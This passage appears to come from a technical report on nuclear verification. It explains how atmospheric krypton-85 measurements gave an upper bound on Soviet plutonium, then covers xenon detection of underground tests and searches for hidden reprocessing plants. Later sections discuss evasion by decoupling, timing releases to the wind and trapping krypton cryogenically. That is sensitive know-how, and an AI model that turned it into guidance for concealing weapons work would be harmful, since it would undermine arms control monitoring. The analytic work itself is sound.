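The calculation also required values for the 1950s, a period with no published measurements from the south. The northern figures, 0.5 picocuries per cubic metre for mid-1955 and 1.9 for mid-1958, came from a curve in a United Nations report, and each was assumed to be uncertain by 50 percent. A simple model of how the gas crosses the equator provided estimates of the southern concentrations.

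The model treats the hemispheres as two boxes of equal size. All the krypton enters the northern box, and the boxes exchange air at a steady rate. If N and S are the amounts in the north and south, and I is the amount that plants release each year, then

dN/dt = I − N/15.5 − (N − S)/T

dS/dt = (N − S)/T − S/15.5

The terms with 15.5 describe radioactive decay. Krypton-85 has a half-life of just under 11 years, so an atom lasts 15.5 years on average. T is the exchange time in years. When T is small, the hemispheres mix quickly and have nearly equal concentrations.

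The world total had risen in roughly a straight line since 1950, which determined I and left T as the only unknown. Choosing T to match the ships' results from the early 1980s gives 1.8 years. The ratio of southern to northern concentration can then be calculated for any earlier date. It is 0.67 in mid-1955, 0.74 in mid-1958, 0.80 in late 1964 and 0.83 in mid-1972. The ratio rises because in the early years most of the gas was new and had not had time to cross the equator.

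The model does not match the measurements from the 1964 and 1972 voyages very well. The measured ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.71, while the modeled ratio rose over the same period. The paper suggests that the early measurements were off by their stated error of 10 percent or that two boxes are too few. But the 1972 value differs from the model by closer to 15 percent.

This has a limited effect on the final estimate of Soviet plutonium. The calculation uses the measured ratios for 1964 and 1972 and relies on the model only for 1955 and 1958, when the world's plants and bomb tests had together released less than 8 million curies. Using the model's ratio for 1972 as well would raise the estimate by about 3 tonnes.

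### From concentration to everything ever released

Converting a concentration into a total requires the volume of the atmosphere. The authors took its mass as 5.2 billion billion kilograms and divided by 1.2929 kilograms per cubic metre, the density of air under standard conditions, which gives 4.02 billion billion cubic metres. One picocurie in each of those cubic metres makes 4.02 million curies. At the start of 1984 the inventory was therefore

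17.9 × 4.02 = 72 million curies

By then a good deal of the krypton released in earlier years had decayed. The amount that decays in any period is the average inventory multiplied by the length of the period and divided by 15.5 years. Between the start of 1981 and the start of 1984 the inventory grew from 66 to 72 million curies, so the decay was

69 × 3 / 15.5 = 13.4 million curies

The plants had released 19.0 million curies in those three years, but the inventory had risen by only 5.6 million, so 13.4 million had decayed. The same calculation for each earlier period brings the total decay since 1950 to about 73 million curies. Total krypton-85 releases by the end of 1983 were 144.8 million curies, with an estimated error of 4.8 million, and about half of that had decayed.

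Daniel Jacob and colleagues at Harvard had used a computer model of the global winds to estimate the inventory from the same Atlantic voyages. Their results were 1.5 percent higher for 1981 and 1.8 percent higher for 1984. The close agreement supports the averaging method, but it is not a test of the ship measurements, which both groups used.

### Subtracting everyone else's krypton

The United States was the largest source of krypton-85 outside the Soviet Union. Reported releases were available for some years, and the rest were calculated from the reactors' heat output, assuming that a plant dissolved the fuel a year after the fissions took place. Hanford's eight original reactors had produced 57 terawatt-days of heat, and the production reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina had produced the same amount. At 0.373 million curies per terawatt-day, each site had released about 21 million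 curies. For Savannah River, the calculated releases agreed well with those reported for 1971 to 1983.

The smaller American sources required more guesswork. The plant in Idaho that dissolved naval and research-reactor fuel reported its releases except from 1957 to 1963, when it was processing very fresh fuel and shorter-lived gases swamped the krypton-85 in its measurements. The authors assumed 50,000 to 100,000 curies a year for the gap, which brought Idaho's total to between 2.0 and 2.3 million. A commercial plant at West Valley, New York, ran from 1966 to 1971. An official estimate put its releases at 1.3 million curies, assuming the fuel had cooled for a year. After considering the start-up dates of the reactors that supplied most of the commercial fuel, the authors assumed five years of cooling and got 0.7 million. That figure excludes some fuel from Hanford that they had already counted.

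Britain reprocessed nearly all its reactor fuel at Windscale, later renamed Sellafield, so its krypton releases could be estimated from the heat its reactors had produced, which was calculated from the electricity they had generated. The estimates accounted for fuel gradually being kept in the reactors longer, which reduced the krypton released per unit of heat. On average, they matched the releases Britain reported from 1971 onward very well.

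Until 1978, the French plant at La Hague in Normandy reported about 50 percent more krypton than the authors could account for from the fuel it said it had processed. The French government did not answer repeated requests for an explanation. The discrepancy disappeared in the figures for 1979 and 1980, and the authors judged that it added less than a million curies to the uncertainty.

The report's text gives 3 million curies for the krypton-85 released by nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but its tables use a later United Nations estimate of 4.3 million. Underground tests would have added less than a million even if all their krypton had leaked out quickly. Some krypton also escapes from undissolved fuel. In 1979, American power reactors leaked about 0.2 percent of the krypton they made. The report applies that rate to all power reactors outside the communist countries, which gives 0.7 million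 curies.

The table gives approximate totals to the end of 1983. The American total and the combined British and French total are calculated from ratios in the paper's text.

| Source | Krypton-85 released (million curies) |
|---|---|
| United States, all reprocessing | 47 |
| Britain and France | 31 |
| Small plants in Europe and Japan | 1.5 |
| Atmospheric bomb tests | 4.3 |
| Underground bomb tests | less than 1 |
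| Leaks from undissolved fuel | 0.7 |
| All sources outside the communist countries, with Soviet and Chinese tests | about 86 |

The paper assumes that this total could be wrong by 10 percent either way. Subtracting it from 144.8 million curies leaves 59 million, which the paper rounds to 60 ± 10 million.

### Why 140 tonnes was an upper bound

Making a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium leads to the release of about 0.43 million curies of krypton-85. The report prints this figure as "per gram," but the arithmetic requires tonnes, since otherwise the entire Soviet stockpile would have weighed 140 grams. The conversion is

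60 million / 0.43 million = 140 tonnes

with an error of 25 tonnes either way.

This estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that all the remaining krypton came from making weapon-grade plutonium. Some must have come from the fuel of Soviet submarines, icebreakers, research reactors, power stations and tritium-producing reactors, and some may have come from China.

The upper bound of 140 tonnes was not strict. It had an error of 25 tonnes, so a cautious reader would have used 165 tonnes. It also depended on Soviet plants releasing nearly all their krypton. The Soviet Union was certainly trapping some, because it was selling krypton-85 abroad at about $300 a curie, but the calculation assumed that the amount was negligible, as it was in the United States.

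The estimate had also changed within a year. The Scientific American article had put Soviet releases through 1984 at about the same level as American ones, but they were about a quarter higher according to the figures in the 1986 report. The authors thank Jacob for pointing out errors in an earlier version of their analysis, and correcting them may explain some of the difference.

### How subtraction magnifies the error

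The total release of 144.8 million curies had an estimated error of 3 percent, and the figure for the other sources had one of 10 percent. The error in the difference between them was 17 percent. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

√(4.8² + 8.6²) = 9.8 million curies

which is a small fraction of 145 million but a large fraction of 59 million. About three quarters of it, measured by the squares, comes from the 10 percent error in the other sources. That 10 percent was a round figure the authors chose, so the ±25 tonnes is largely a matter of judgment.

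The problem was worse at earlier dates, when the Soviet share was smaller. The next table gives the calculation for each date, in millions of curies.

| Date | Total released so far | Other sources | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1955 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.6 ± 1.0 |
| Mid-1958 | 7.7 ± 3.2 | 7.7 | 0.0 ± 3.3 |
| Late 1964 | 41.5 ± 5.0 | 29.2 | 12.3 ± 5.8 |
| Mid-1972 | 75.2 ± 7.4 | 52.5 | 22.7 ± 9.0 |
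| Start of 1981 | 125.7 ± 4.6 | 74.5 | 51.2 ± 8.4 |
| Start of 1984 | 144.8 ± 4.8 | 85.6 | 59.2 ± 10.2 |

The remainder for 1955 is negative, which is physically impossible, and the remainder for 1958 is zero, although the Soviet Union had by then been separating plutonium for nine years. The published measurements show only that by mid-1958 it had probably released no more than about 3 million curies of krypton-85, the equivalent of 8 tonnes of plutonium. The secret American flights presumably gave better estimates, but errors in the subtraction limited those too. If the total for 1958 had been accurate to 5 percent and the other sources to 10 percent, the Soviet figure would still have had an error of about 2 tonnes.

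The calculation treated the errors at different dates as unrelated, although some of them were shared. If the ratio used for the stratosphere was wrong, for example, every inventory was wrong in the same direction. A shared error of 5 percent would shift the total release by 7 million curies instead of 4.8 million. This would widen the final range only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from other sources.

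The table changes one input at a time to show which ones matter. It takes the mass of the atmosphere from Zappala, Bailey and colleagues (2017), *Setting a Limit on Anthropogenic Sources of Atmospheric 81Kr*, a study of a different krypton isotope. For the northern average, it uses 95 percent of Freiburg's background level, which Wolfgang Weiss, who ran the Freiburg measurements, suggested. The ships' results implied 91.5 percent.

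| Change | Effect on the 140 tonnes |
|---|---|
| Other sources 10 percent larger | −20 |
| 17 terabecquerels of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium instead of 16 | −9 |
| 14 terabecquerels per kilogram | +19 |
| Northern average set at 95 percent of Freiburg's level | +9 |
| Mass of the atmosphere 5.1 instead of 5.2 billion billion kilograms | −6 |
| Power-reactor fuel leaking 1 percent of its krypton instead of 0.2 | −6 |
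| Atmospheric tests releasing 3 million curies instead of 4.3 million | +3 |

Most of these could make the estimate too high or too low, and some would cancel out. The assumption that all the krypton came from weapon-grade production can only make the estimate too high, and better air measurements would not correct it. It is the most important assumption in the calculation, and it was tested on the United States.

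### The test on the United States

American plants had released about 47 million curies of krypton-85. If all of it were a by-product of making weapon-grade plutonium, the American stockpile would be 110 tonnes. The estimate from other data was 90 ± 7 tonnes at the start of 1984, so the krypton method gave a figure about a fifth too high.

The two figures, 110 and 90 tonnes, differ for two reasons. The heat from the Hanford and Savannah River production reactors corresponds to 99 tonnes of plutonium. The other 11 tonnes in the krypton figure come from gas released by naval, research and power-reactor fuel, and by a newer Hanford reactor that usually made a lower grade of plutonium. The drop from 99 to 90 tonnes has little to do with krypton and arose because some of the reactors' capacity had gone into making tritium, and because the United States had lost about two tonnes of plutonium in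 processing and used up perhaps three more in bomb tests.

This tested only the final conversion. Most of the American krypton was calculated from the same heat records as the plutonium, so the comparison could not check the atmospheric measurements or the amounts subtracted. It did give a rough idea of how much an upper bound of this kind overstates a stockpile. Reducing the Soviet figure in the same proportion gives a stockpile of about 115 tonnes, provided that the Soviet Union had a similar mix of reactors.

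### Estimates from the reactors' own histories

Moscow has never declared how much weapon-grade plutonium it made. Analysts could properly check their figure for Soviet production only after the Soviet Union collapsed and Russians began publishing documents and memoirs about the production reactors. In *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, Diakov (2011) calculated each reactor's output from its power and operating time.

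The first Soviet production reactor, at the Mayak site in the Urals, was designed to run at 100 megawatts, but from 1950 to 1954 it averaged about 180. Operators unloaded 95 tonnes of uranium after the equivalent of 94 days at full power. With time for refuelling and repairs, each cycle took 103 days, so the reactor discharged about 340 tonnes of fuel a year, containing 58 kilograms of plutonium. Engineers later increased the flow of cooling water and improved the fuel, and by 1965 it was running at 900 megawatts. The largest Siberian reactors each made about half a tonne of plutonium a year.

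Diakov's total is 145 ± 8 tonnes, and nearly all of the error comes from two uncertainties. He did not know exactly how quickly engineers had raised the reactors' power, which could change the total by 5 tonnes. He also allowed for a 5 percent error in the reactors' final power, which could change it by 6 tonnes.

The krypton estimate of 140 tonnes is close to Diakov's total of 145, but the two cover different periods. The krypton estimate stops at the end of 1983, while Diakov's total runs to 2010, when the last reactor closed. Comparing them requires subtracting the later production from Diakov's total. Diakov estimates that the reactors made about 4.5 tonnes a year from 1966 to 1990, which gives about 31 tonnes for 1984 to 1990. Five large reactors were still running in 1991, and two of them closed in 1992, which suggests another 7 tonnes or so by September 1994. The remaining three made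 15 tonnes after that. Subtracting all this leaves about 90 tonnes at the end of 1983.

That figure could be off by several tonnes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008) quotes an unnamed source who said that the last three reactors had made 18 tonnes since 1994, not 15. But no plausible adjustment would bring the figure close to 140 tonnes. The upper bound was correct, but it was about 50% above actual production, which was below even the krypton range's low end of 115 tonnes.

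Several other estimates exist, but they often measure different things. Diakov's own institute, the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Russia, had earlier put Cold War production at about 126 tonnes. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) gives a stock of about 145 tonnes in 2008, an estimate that could be wrong by 30 percent. Diakov's estimate two years later was the same number, but it was for total production rather than the plutonium Russia still had.

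Diakov estimates that about 17 tonnes had gone into bomb tests and waste or been lost in the warheads of three sunken submarines. That leaves 128 tonnes, which is also the figure in Kovchegin (2020), *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition*. Russia has promised not to use 40 tonnes of this in weapons. Of these, 25 tonnes came from the military stockpile and 15 from the last three reactors, whose output Diakov counts separately. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* gives 193 tonnes at the start of 2024 because it includes 65 tonnes of civilian plutonium from power-station fuel.

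| Estimate | What it measures | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel and colleagues | Separated by the end of 1983, upper bound | 140 ± 25 |
| Worked out from Diakov | Weapon-grade, produced by the end of 1983 | about 90 |
| Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies | Weapon-grade, produced during the Cold War | about 126 |
| Diakov | Weapon-grade, produced from 1948 to 2010 | 145 ± 8 |
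| Kovchegin | Weapon-grade, still held | 128 ± 8 |
| Kovchegin | Weapon-grade, available for weapons | 88 |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | All separated plutonium, start of 2024 | 193 |

### Where the extra krypton came from

Making 90 tonnes of plutonium would have released about 39 million curies of krypton-85, but the Soviet share estimated from air measurements was 59 million. The 20 million difference is twice the stated error, so part of it was probably krypton-85 from other fuel.

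One likely source is RT-1, a plant at Mayak that the authors did not know about. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, it opened in 1976 with a design capacity of 400 tonnes of power-reactor fuel a year. It could also take naval and research-reactor fuel. Relying on a report by a contractor to the US Department of Energy, the authors wrote that the Soviet Union had no commercial-size plant for dissolving power-reactor fuel, only an experimental one that handled three kilograms of uranium a day.

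RT-1's releases before 1984 can be estimated only roughly. Diakov reports that it had accumulated 47.7 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 2009. If it did so at an even rate, it had separated about 10 tonnes by the end of 1983. Separating those 10 tonnes would have released perhaps 7 million curies of krypton-85, given the higher ratio of krypton to plutonium in power-reactor fuel and a few years' cooling. The reactors built at Mayak mainly to make tritium and other isotopes could have added no more than 2 million curies, even if they had run at full power throughout.

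This accounts for nearly half of the extra krypton. Naval fuel and Chinese plants may have supplied some of the rest, but the remaining gap of about 11 million curies is close to the estimated error of 10 million, so it needs no special explanation.

### The rate of production

The figures also give an estimate of how fast the Soviet Union was making plutonium. Between mid-1972 and the start of 1984, the remainder grew by 36.5 million curies, or 3.2 million a year. This corresponds to 7.4 ± 2.8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the peak American rate of the early 1960s. The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had therefore probably not cut back its production.

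Diakov's reactor histories support that conclusion, since they show a steady rate from the mid-1960s to 1990. But his rate, 4.5 tonnes a year, is just below the krypton range. The krypton figures also suggest that Soviet production more than doubled after 1972, from about 3 tonnes a year to more than 7, and the reactor histories show no such jump. RT-1 may explain part of the apparent increase. The unusually low southern readings from the 1972 voyage may explain another part. If these readings were too low, they would have made Soviet releases look too small before 1972 and too large afterwards.

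These errors were too large for the purpose that had prompted the study. The authors had proposed in Scientific American that verification of a treaty ending production should detect, within a few years, any cheating that increased a stockpile by more than one percent a year, or about a tonne of plutonium. The krypton estimate, averaged over eleven and a half years, was uncertain by nearly three times that much. For the three years from 1981 to 1984, it was 6 tonnes a year, with an error of 4. Measurements of the world's air could not have shown whether a secret plant was adding a tonne a year, but they could show that the Soviet stockpile was roughly the size of the American one and not several times larger, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies could otherwise have established in 1986.

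## How the signals weaken and how they can be suppressed

Filter papers could reveal the first Soviet bomb because it exploded in the open air, and krypton-85 could reveal Soviet plutonium because the air had held almost none of the gas before 1944. Neither condition holds today, so although fission still unavoidably makes the same atoms, they can go undetected.

### Bomb debris after testing moved underground

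The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space. Underground tests remained legal, and Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later* that all the nuclear-weapon states continued them. France and China did not sign the treaty and also kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980, so filters still caught debris from their tests.

An underground nuclear explosion melts the rock around it. As the melt cools into glass, it traps most of the fission products that would otherwise form airborne dust, and the rock above holds in much of the rest. Containment sometimes fails, as it did in the American Baneberry test in Nevada in December 1970. A few minutes after the explosion, a fissure opened in the ground and released a cloud of radioactive dust and gas that rose about three kilometres.

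Xenon is harder to contain than dust because it does not bind to the glass and can seep up through cracks for weeks, especially when falling air pressure at the surface draws gas out of the ground. Very little has to escape to be detectable. A one-kiloton fission explosion makes about 10 million billion becquerels of xenon-133, and today's monitoring stations must be able to detect a thousandth of a becquerel per cubic metre. If a thousandth of the xenon leaked out, it could bring a layer of air one kilometre deep over an area the size of China up to that level, before any of it decayed.

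These stations belong to the network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The network operates anyway, and 307 of its 337 planned facilities are certified, according to Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary. Most record waves in the ground, the ocean or the air, and the others measure radioactivity.

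Schoeppner reports a calculation that 80 radionuclide stations would detect a one-kiloton explosion with 90 percent certainty, and that 40 would be enough for xenon. That certainty can hardly apply to a well-sealed underground test, since nobody can predict how much gas will leak. The stations measure four xenon isotopes with half-lives from nine hours to twelve days. Their ratios help date a release and distinguish a bomb from a reactor, much as the cerium ratio did in 1949. Plants that make medical isotopes complicate this, because they process freshly irradiated uranium and can release xenon in proportions similar to a bomb's.

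Aircraft can often reach the gas sooner. The US Air Force now flies WC-135R jets, converted tankers that catch particles on filter papers and compress air into tanks for gas analysis. Commanders can send them wherever meteorologists expect a plume.

North Korea's underground tests show how much detection depends on leakage. Two days after the first test, on 9 October 2006, an American aircraft collected air containing radioactive debris, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. This confirmation was useful because the explosion had a yield of less than a kiloton, which conventional explosives could have produced. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada, some 7,000 kilometres away, detected xenon-133. In May 2009 North Korea exploded a much more powerful bomb, but the test-ban stations found no xenon from it. After the third test, in February 2013, nearly eight weeks passed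 before a Japanese station detected xenon, and by then less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remained.

### The disputed Chinese test of June 2020

In November 2025 President Trump claimed in a television interview that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and used "decoupling" to hide its activities. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies".

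Decoupling means exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, so that the blast pushes less hard on the rock and sends out weaker seismic waves. Decoupling does not change how much xenon the bomb makes.

The CTBTO replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), which put the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A test in the hundreds of tonnes could therefore escape detection, even without decoupling.

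Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. He said there was very little chance it was anything but "a singular explosion". Floyd confirmed that the network had detected something at that time, but he described two very small events 12 seconds apart. The positions he gave are about 60 kilometres apart. If they were accurate, one explosion could not have caused both events, but positions calculated from such weak signals are very rough.

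Outside experts were not convinced. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratio of the different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But he thought it could still have been a natural event, because the signal was weak and came from a single station. Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College had earlier searched public seismic data for that day and found no sign of an explosion near the site. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reanalysed the records, starting from the possibilities that the event was below the network's threshold, that the data centre missed it, or that nothing happened.

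The public argument has been about seismic waves. New air samples cannot settle it, because about 390 half-lives of xenon-133 passed between the alleged test and DiNanno's speech. Only readings or samples from the summer of 2020 could contain evidence of the test. Xenon in them would support the American claim if its isotopes indicated a bomb and wind patterns traced it to Lop Nur. A lack of xenon would be only weak evidence against the claim, since the stations also detected none from North Korea's much larger test in 2009.

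On-site inspectors could look for gas much closer to its source, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The CTBTO is practising for such inspections, and Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reports that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026.

The United States is also working on seismic detection. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* that on 30 September 2026 the government set off conventional explosives underground to help improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test.

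### The rising krypton background

Krypton-85 escapes easily from a reprocessing plant, but the air now contains so much of it that a new release is hard to notice. At the start of 1984 the atmosphere held about 72 million curies, or 2,700 petabecquerels. By 2018, according to Schoeppner, it held about twice as much. Most of the increase came from civilian plants, which dissolve power-reactor fuel in far larger quantities than a weapons programme needs.

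*Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* (Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker, 2015) estimates that the ten plants active in 2010 released about 351 petabecquerels, including 226 from the French plant at La Hague. An inventory of 5,500 petabecquerels loses about 355 a year to decay, so these releases keep the total roughly constant.

German measurements show this balance. In *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, Brander, Ross and colleagues use weekly samples collected by the country's radiation protection office, which began sampling in 1973. They find a roughly steady baseline since about 2005, with a slight decline since 2017. Britain's two reprocessing plants at Sellafield closed in 2018 and 2022, which reduced new releases, but the older gas will take decades to decay.

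A hidden plant adds very little in comparison. Schoeppner assumes that separating 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for a first bomb, releases at least 128 terabecquerels. In 2010, La Hague released that much every five hours.

A high background makes plumes harder to detect even when it is steady, because measurement errors grow with it. Air in the Northern Hemisphere held about 0.02 becquerels of krypton-85 per cubic metre in 1955 and about 1.5 in 2006. Schoeppner gives the usual systematic error as 3 percent, which at the 2006 level is 0.045 becquerels per cubic metre, more than twice the 1955 background. To be safe, Schoeppner and colleagues count a plume as detectable only if it raises the concentration by 10 percent, or 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre.

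The background also varies near working plants as the wind shifts their plumes. Known plants cause variations of more than 10 percent over about 40 percent of the world's land, by the same paper's estimate. An unexpectedly high reading there may just come from gas released at La Hague or Mayak.

The paper tests this with three imaginary plants. The plant in South America raised the krypton level noticeably over 175,000 square kilometres, because the Southern Hemisphere has no other fresh plumes that could be confused with its own. The plant in central France had a negligible effect compared with the emissions from La Hague. The plant on the American Great Plains would probably also have stayed hidden, even though no other reprocessing plant operated nearby, because strong, steady winds there dilute the gas quickly.

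### What the Karlsruhe samples showed

The best field test of detection at a distance used a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in West Germany. Between 1985 and 1988, scientists took weekly air samples at five distances from the plant and compared them with its operations. The fuel released 28 terabecquerels of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, about twice the figure for weapon-grade material. Separating 4 kilograms in a week at Karlsruhe therefore released about as much krypton-85 as separating 8 kilograms in a week at a weapons plant.

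| Distance from the plant | Chance that a weekly sample reveals 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium | Smallest detectable amount per week |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 km | 80 to 90% | 2 g |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g |

Up to 40 kilometres away, fewer than 3.5 percent of samples gave a false alarm, which could still mean nearly two a year at each station. Someone watching one plant could check them all, but a network of several hundred stations with the same rate would produce several hundred false alarms a year.

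The last column gives what a station could detect in good conditions, usually when the wind blew toward it. At 130 kilometres, a weekly sample missed even eight times the stated minimum in 85 percent of weeks, so the detection rates do not support Schoeppner's description of these amounts as reliably detectable. A repeat of the trial now would probably give somewhat worse results, because the average northern background in the mid-1980s was only about half its 2006 level, yet Schoeppner presents the amounts as valid for today's background.

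Wind and terrain also make a large difference. Measurements near the Japanese plant at Tokai gave a minimum of 6,300 grams a week at 60 kilometres, six times the Karlsruhe figure at more than twice the distance.

The *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, is more optimistic. It states that field tests have shown reliable detection about 100 kilometres downwind of small plants. A fixed station is downwind only some of the time, but a plant that runs for months gives it many chances to detect a release. If the chance of detection were 15 percent each week and the weeks were independent, the chance of at least one detection in eight weeks would be 73 percent.

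### Searching for a hidden plant

Anyone looking for a secret reprocessing plant has to search without knowing where to put the detectors. Satellites can usually find reactors, which look distinctive and give off a lot of heat. A purpose-built reprocessing plant has thick concrete walls that might be visible to satellites during construction, but a smaller plant could fit into an ordinary industrial building. A 1977 American design study described a "quick and simple" plant that could use tanks and other equipment from the wine, dairy or oil industries. According to Schoeppner, the plant could in theory be built in only four to six months and then separate enough plutonium for a bomb in a week.

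In 2007, Israel bombed a facility at al-Kibar in Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later confirmed had been a reactor. As of 2018, nobody had identified a plant for separating the reactor's plutonium, if one existed.

Fixed krypton stations would be too expensive for a wide search. Xenon stations can be 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres apart because the xenon background is low. For krypton, Schoeppner considers a European network that would need hundreds of stations, spaced 300 kilometres apart. Each xenon station costs $1 million to $2 million to build, so a krypton network at similar prices could cost several hundred million dollars. It might still miss a small plant, whose detectable plume covers about 850 square kilometres on average, the area of a circle reaching only 16 kilometres from the plant. Plant operators could also use weather forecasts to release gas when the wind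 was blowing away from the nearest station.

Schoeppner therefore proposes taking air samples at random places, chosen each morning or the day before so that the operators cannot prepare. If a plume covers an area a within a region of area A, the chance that at least one of n samples falls inside it is

chance = 1 − (1 − a/A)^n

The plant needs time to separate enough plutonium for a bomb, so the searchers can spread their samples over that period. The formula and Schoeppner's average plume areas give the following numbers of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of detection in a region of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of China or the United States.

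| Time to separate 8 kg | Plume area today (km²) | Samples per day today | Plume area after 30 years without emissions (km²) | Samples per day then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 850 | 74 | 18,000 | 3.5 |
| 1 month | 23,000 | 33 | 275,000 | 2.8 |
| 1 week | 120,000 | 27 | 1,200,000 | 2.6 |

Schoeppner's own figures are higher. He gives about 50 samples a day for a plant that makes a bomb's worth of plutonium in a month, and about 150 for one that takes a year. With only 50 a day, the chance of finding the slower plant falls to about 50 percent. His figures are for a region with moderate fluctuations from known plants, which may explain the difference.

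The table shows why small plants benefit most from the background. A plant that works slowly gives searchers more time to find it, but its plume is so much smaller that, against today's background, they need more samples every day. Without the background, the two effects would nearly cancel, and finding any of these plants would take about three samples a day.

Collecting fifty samples a day would produce more than 18,000 a year. Aircraft or drones would have to descend below one or two kilometres to collect each one, because gas from a recent release is too dilute above that height. A conventional counter can analyse two to six samples a day, so laboratories would need between 9 and 25 counters. Governments would also have to let the aircraft in.

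The search would also produce false alarms. Schoeppner and colleagues map the normal variation of krypton-85 as one standard deviation. If searchers treated every reading more than one standard deviation above the mean as suspicious, about 16 percent of ordinary samples would be false alarms, or eight out of 50 every day. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also shrink the detectable part of the plume. Samplers could check an alarm by returning to the same place the next day, though the wind might have changed by then.

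*Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*, a 2016 modelling study by Schoeppner and Glaser, concludes that only plants separating at least 8 kilograms of plutonium a week have a chance of being found at a feasible cost. Schoeppner's 2018 report cites that study for its plume areas but concludes that a search could possibly find a plant separating the same amount in a month. The two conclusions differ mainly over how many flights and laboratories a government or agency would pay for. No such search was under way in 2016 or 2018. The Additional Protocol, an agreement for wider inspections, in principle allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to sample the environment over wide areas in states that accept it, but the agency's board must first approve the method.

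New detectors would make sampling cheaper. Atom trap trace analysis uses lasers to catch krypton-85 atoms and count them individually, without waiting for them to decay. It needs one or two litres of air instead of at least 200, and a small drone could carry several samples. Researchers in Hamburg have built equipment that extracts enough krypton for this analysis from two litres of air, although it recovers only about 38 percent of the krypton. But better detectors cannot be used to distinguish krypton from a hidden plant from krypton released at La Hague.

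Lowering the background would help more. Schoeppner estimates that if all declared plants stopped releasing krypton, the number of samples needed would fall on average by about 20 percent immediately, 60 percent after ten years and 90 percent after thirty. Publishing detailed records of their releases would help less, reducing the number by about 10 percent in regions with a high background. Brander and colleagues have tried using such records from La Hague to calculate how much of the krypton at German stations came from that plant. They leave open whether the method could identify a new plant.

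### Watching a known site

It is much easier to check whether a known plant is operating. Inspectors can put detectors where they will usually be downwind of it, learn the normal readings, and wait for a change. Schoeppner estimates that two or three stations around a closed plant could confirm that it had stayed closed.

Even this works best from inside the country. At North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon, hills and local winds tend to keep the gas nearby. Schoeppner calculates that a detector outside the country would probably miss a campaign (a period in which the plant processes a batch of fuel) unless the plant separated about 8 kilograms of plutonium a week, which is about as much as the known reactor there makes in a year. In Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, a detector could pick up the gas on about 15 percent of days when the plant was separating 8 kilograms every two months.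 A four-month campaign at that rate would therefore give about 18 days with a signal.

American intelligence seems to have tried this. In the mid- to late 1990s, the CIA supplied detection equipment to Russian intelligence, which installed it in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang. Schoeppner notes that people have assumed the equipment measured krypton-85.

Israel's plant at Dimona is easier to monitor from abroad. If it separates 18 kilograms of plutonium a year at a steady rate, a detector in south-western Jordan would detect it on about 10 percent of days. Releases in batches would be detectable from further away.

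These stations can show that a plant is running, but they cannot measure its output well. A strong reading may mean a large release or a wind blowing straight from the chimney to the station. The stations would be useful for monitoring a shutdown, but not for checking whether a plant was separating more plutonium than its owners declared.

### Trapping the gas

The most developed method of trapping krypton is cryogenic distillation, which separates it from the plant's waste gas by its boiling point, as laboratories do with air samples. Schoeppner reports removal rates of 99 to 99.9 percent, though operators have not always achieved them. Other systems dissolve the krypton in a liquid, which has removed up to 99 percent of it in laboratory tests, or collect it on charcoal or porous minerals.

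The Karlsruhe results give a rough idea of how much this would help. A plant that separated 8 kilograms of plutonium a week and removed 99 percent of its krypton would release as much krypton as an ordinary plant separating 80 grams a week. That is below the detectable minimum at 39 kilometres but above it at 5. With 99.9 percent removal, the release would match that of an ordinary plant separating 8 grams a week, and a detector would have to be closer than 5 kilometres to pick it up.

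Ozone can build up in cryogenic capture equipment and explode, and charcoal traps can catch fire when operators heat them to recover the gas. The waste gas also contains about ten times as much xenon as krypton, and the xenon takes up space in the trap unless another system removes it first. No ready-made system exists, so anyone trying to hide the krypton would have to build a prototype, and the prototype might slow the whole plant down.

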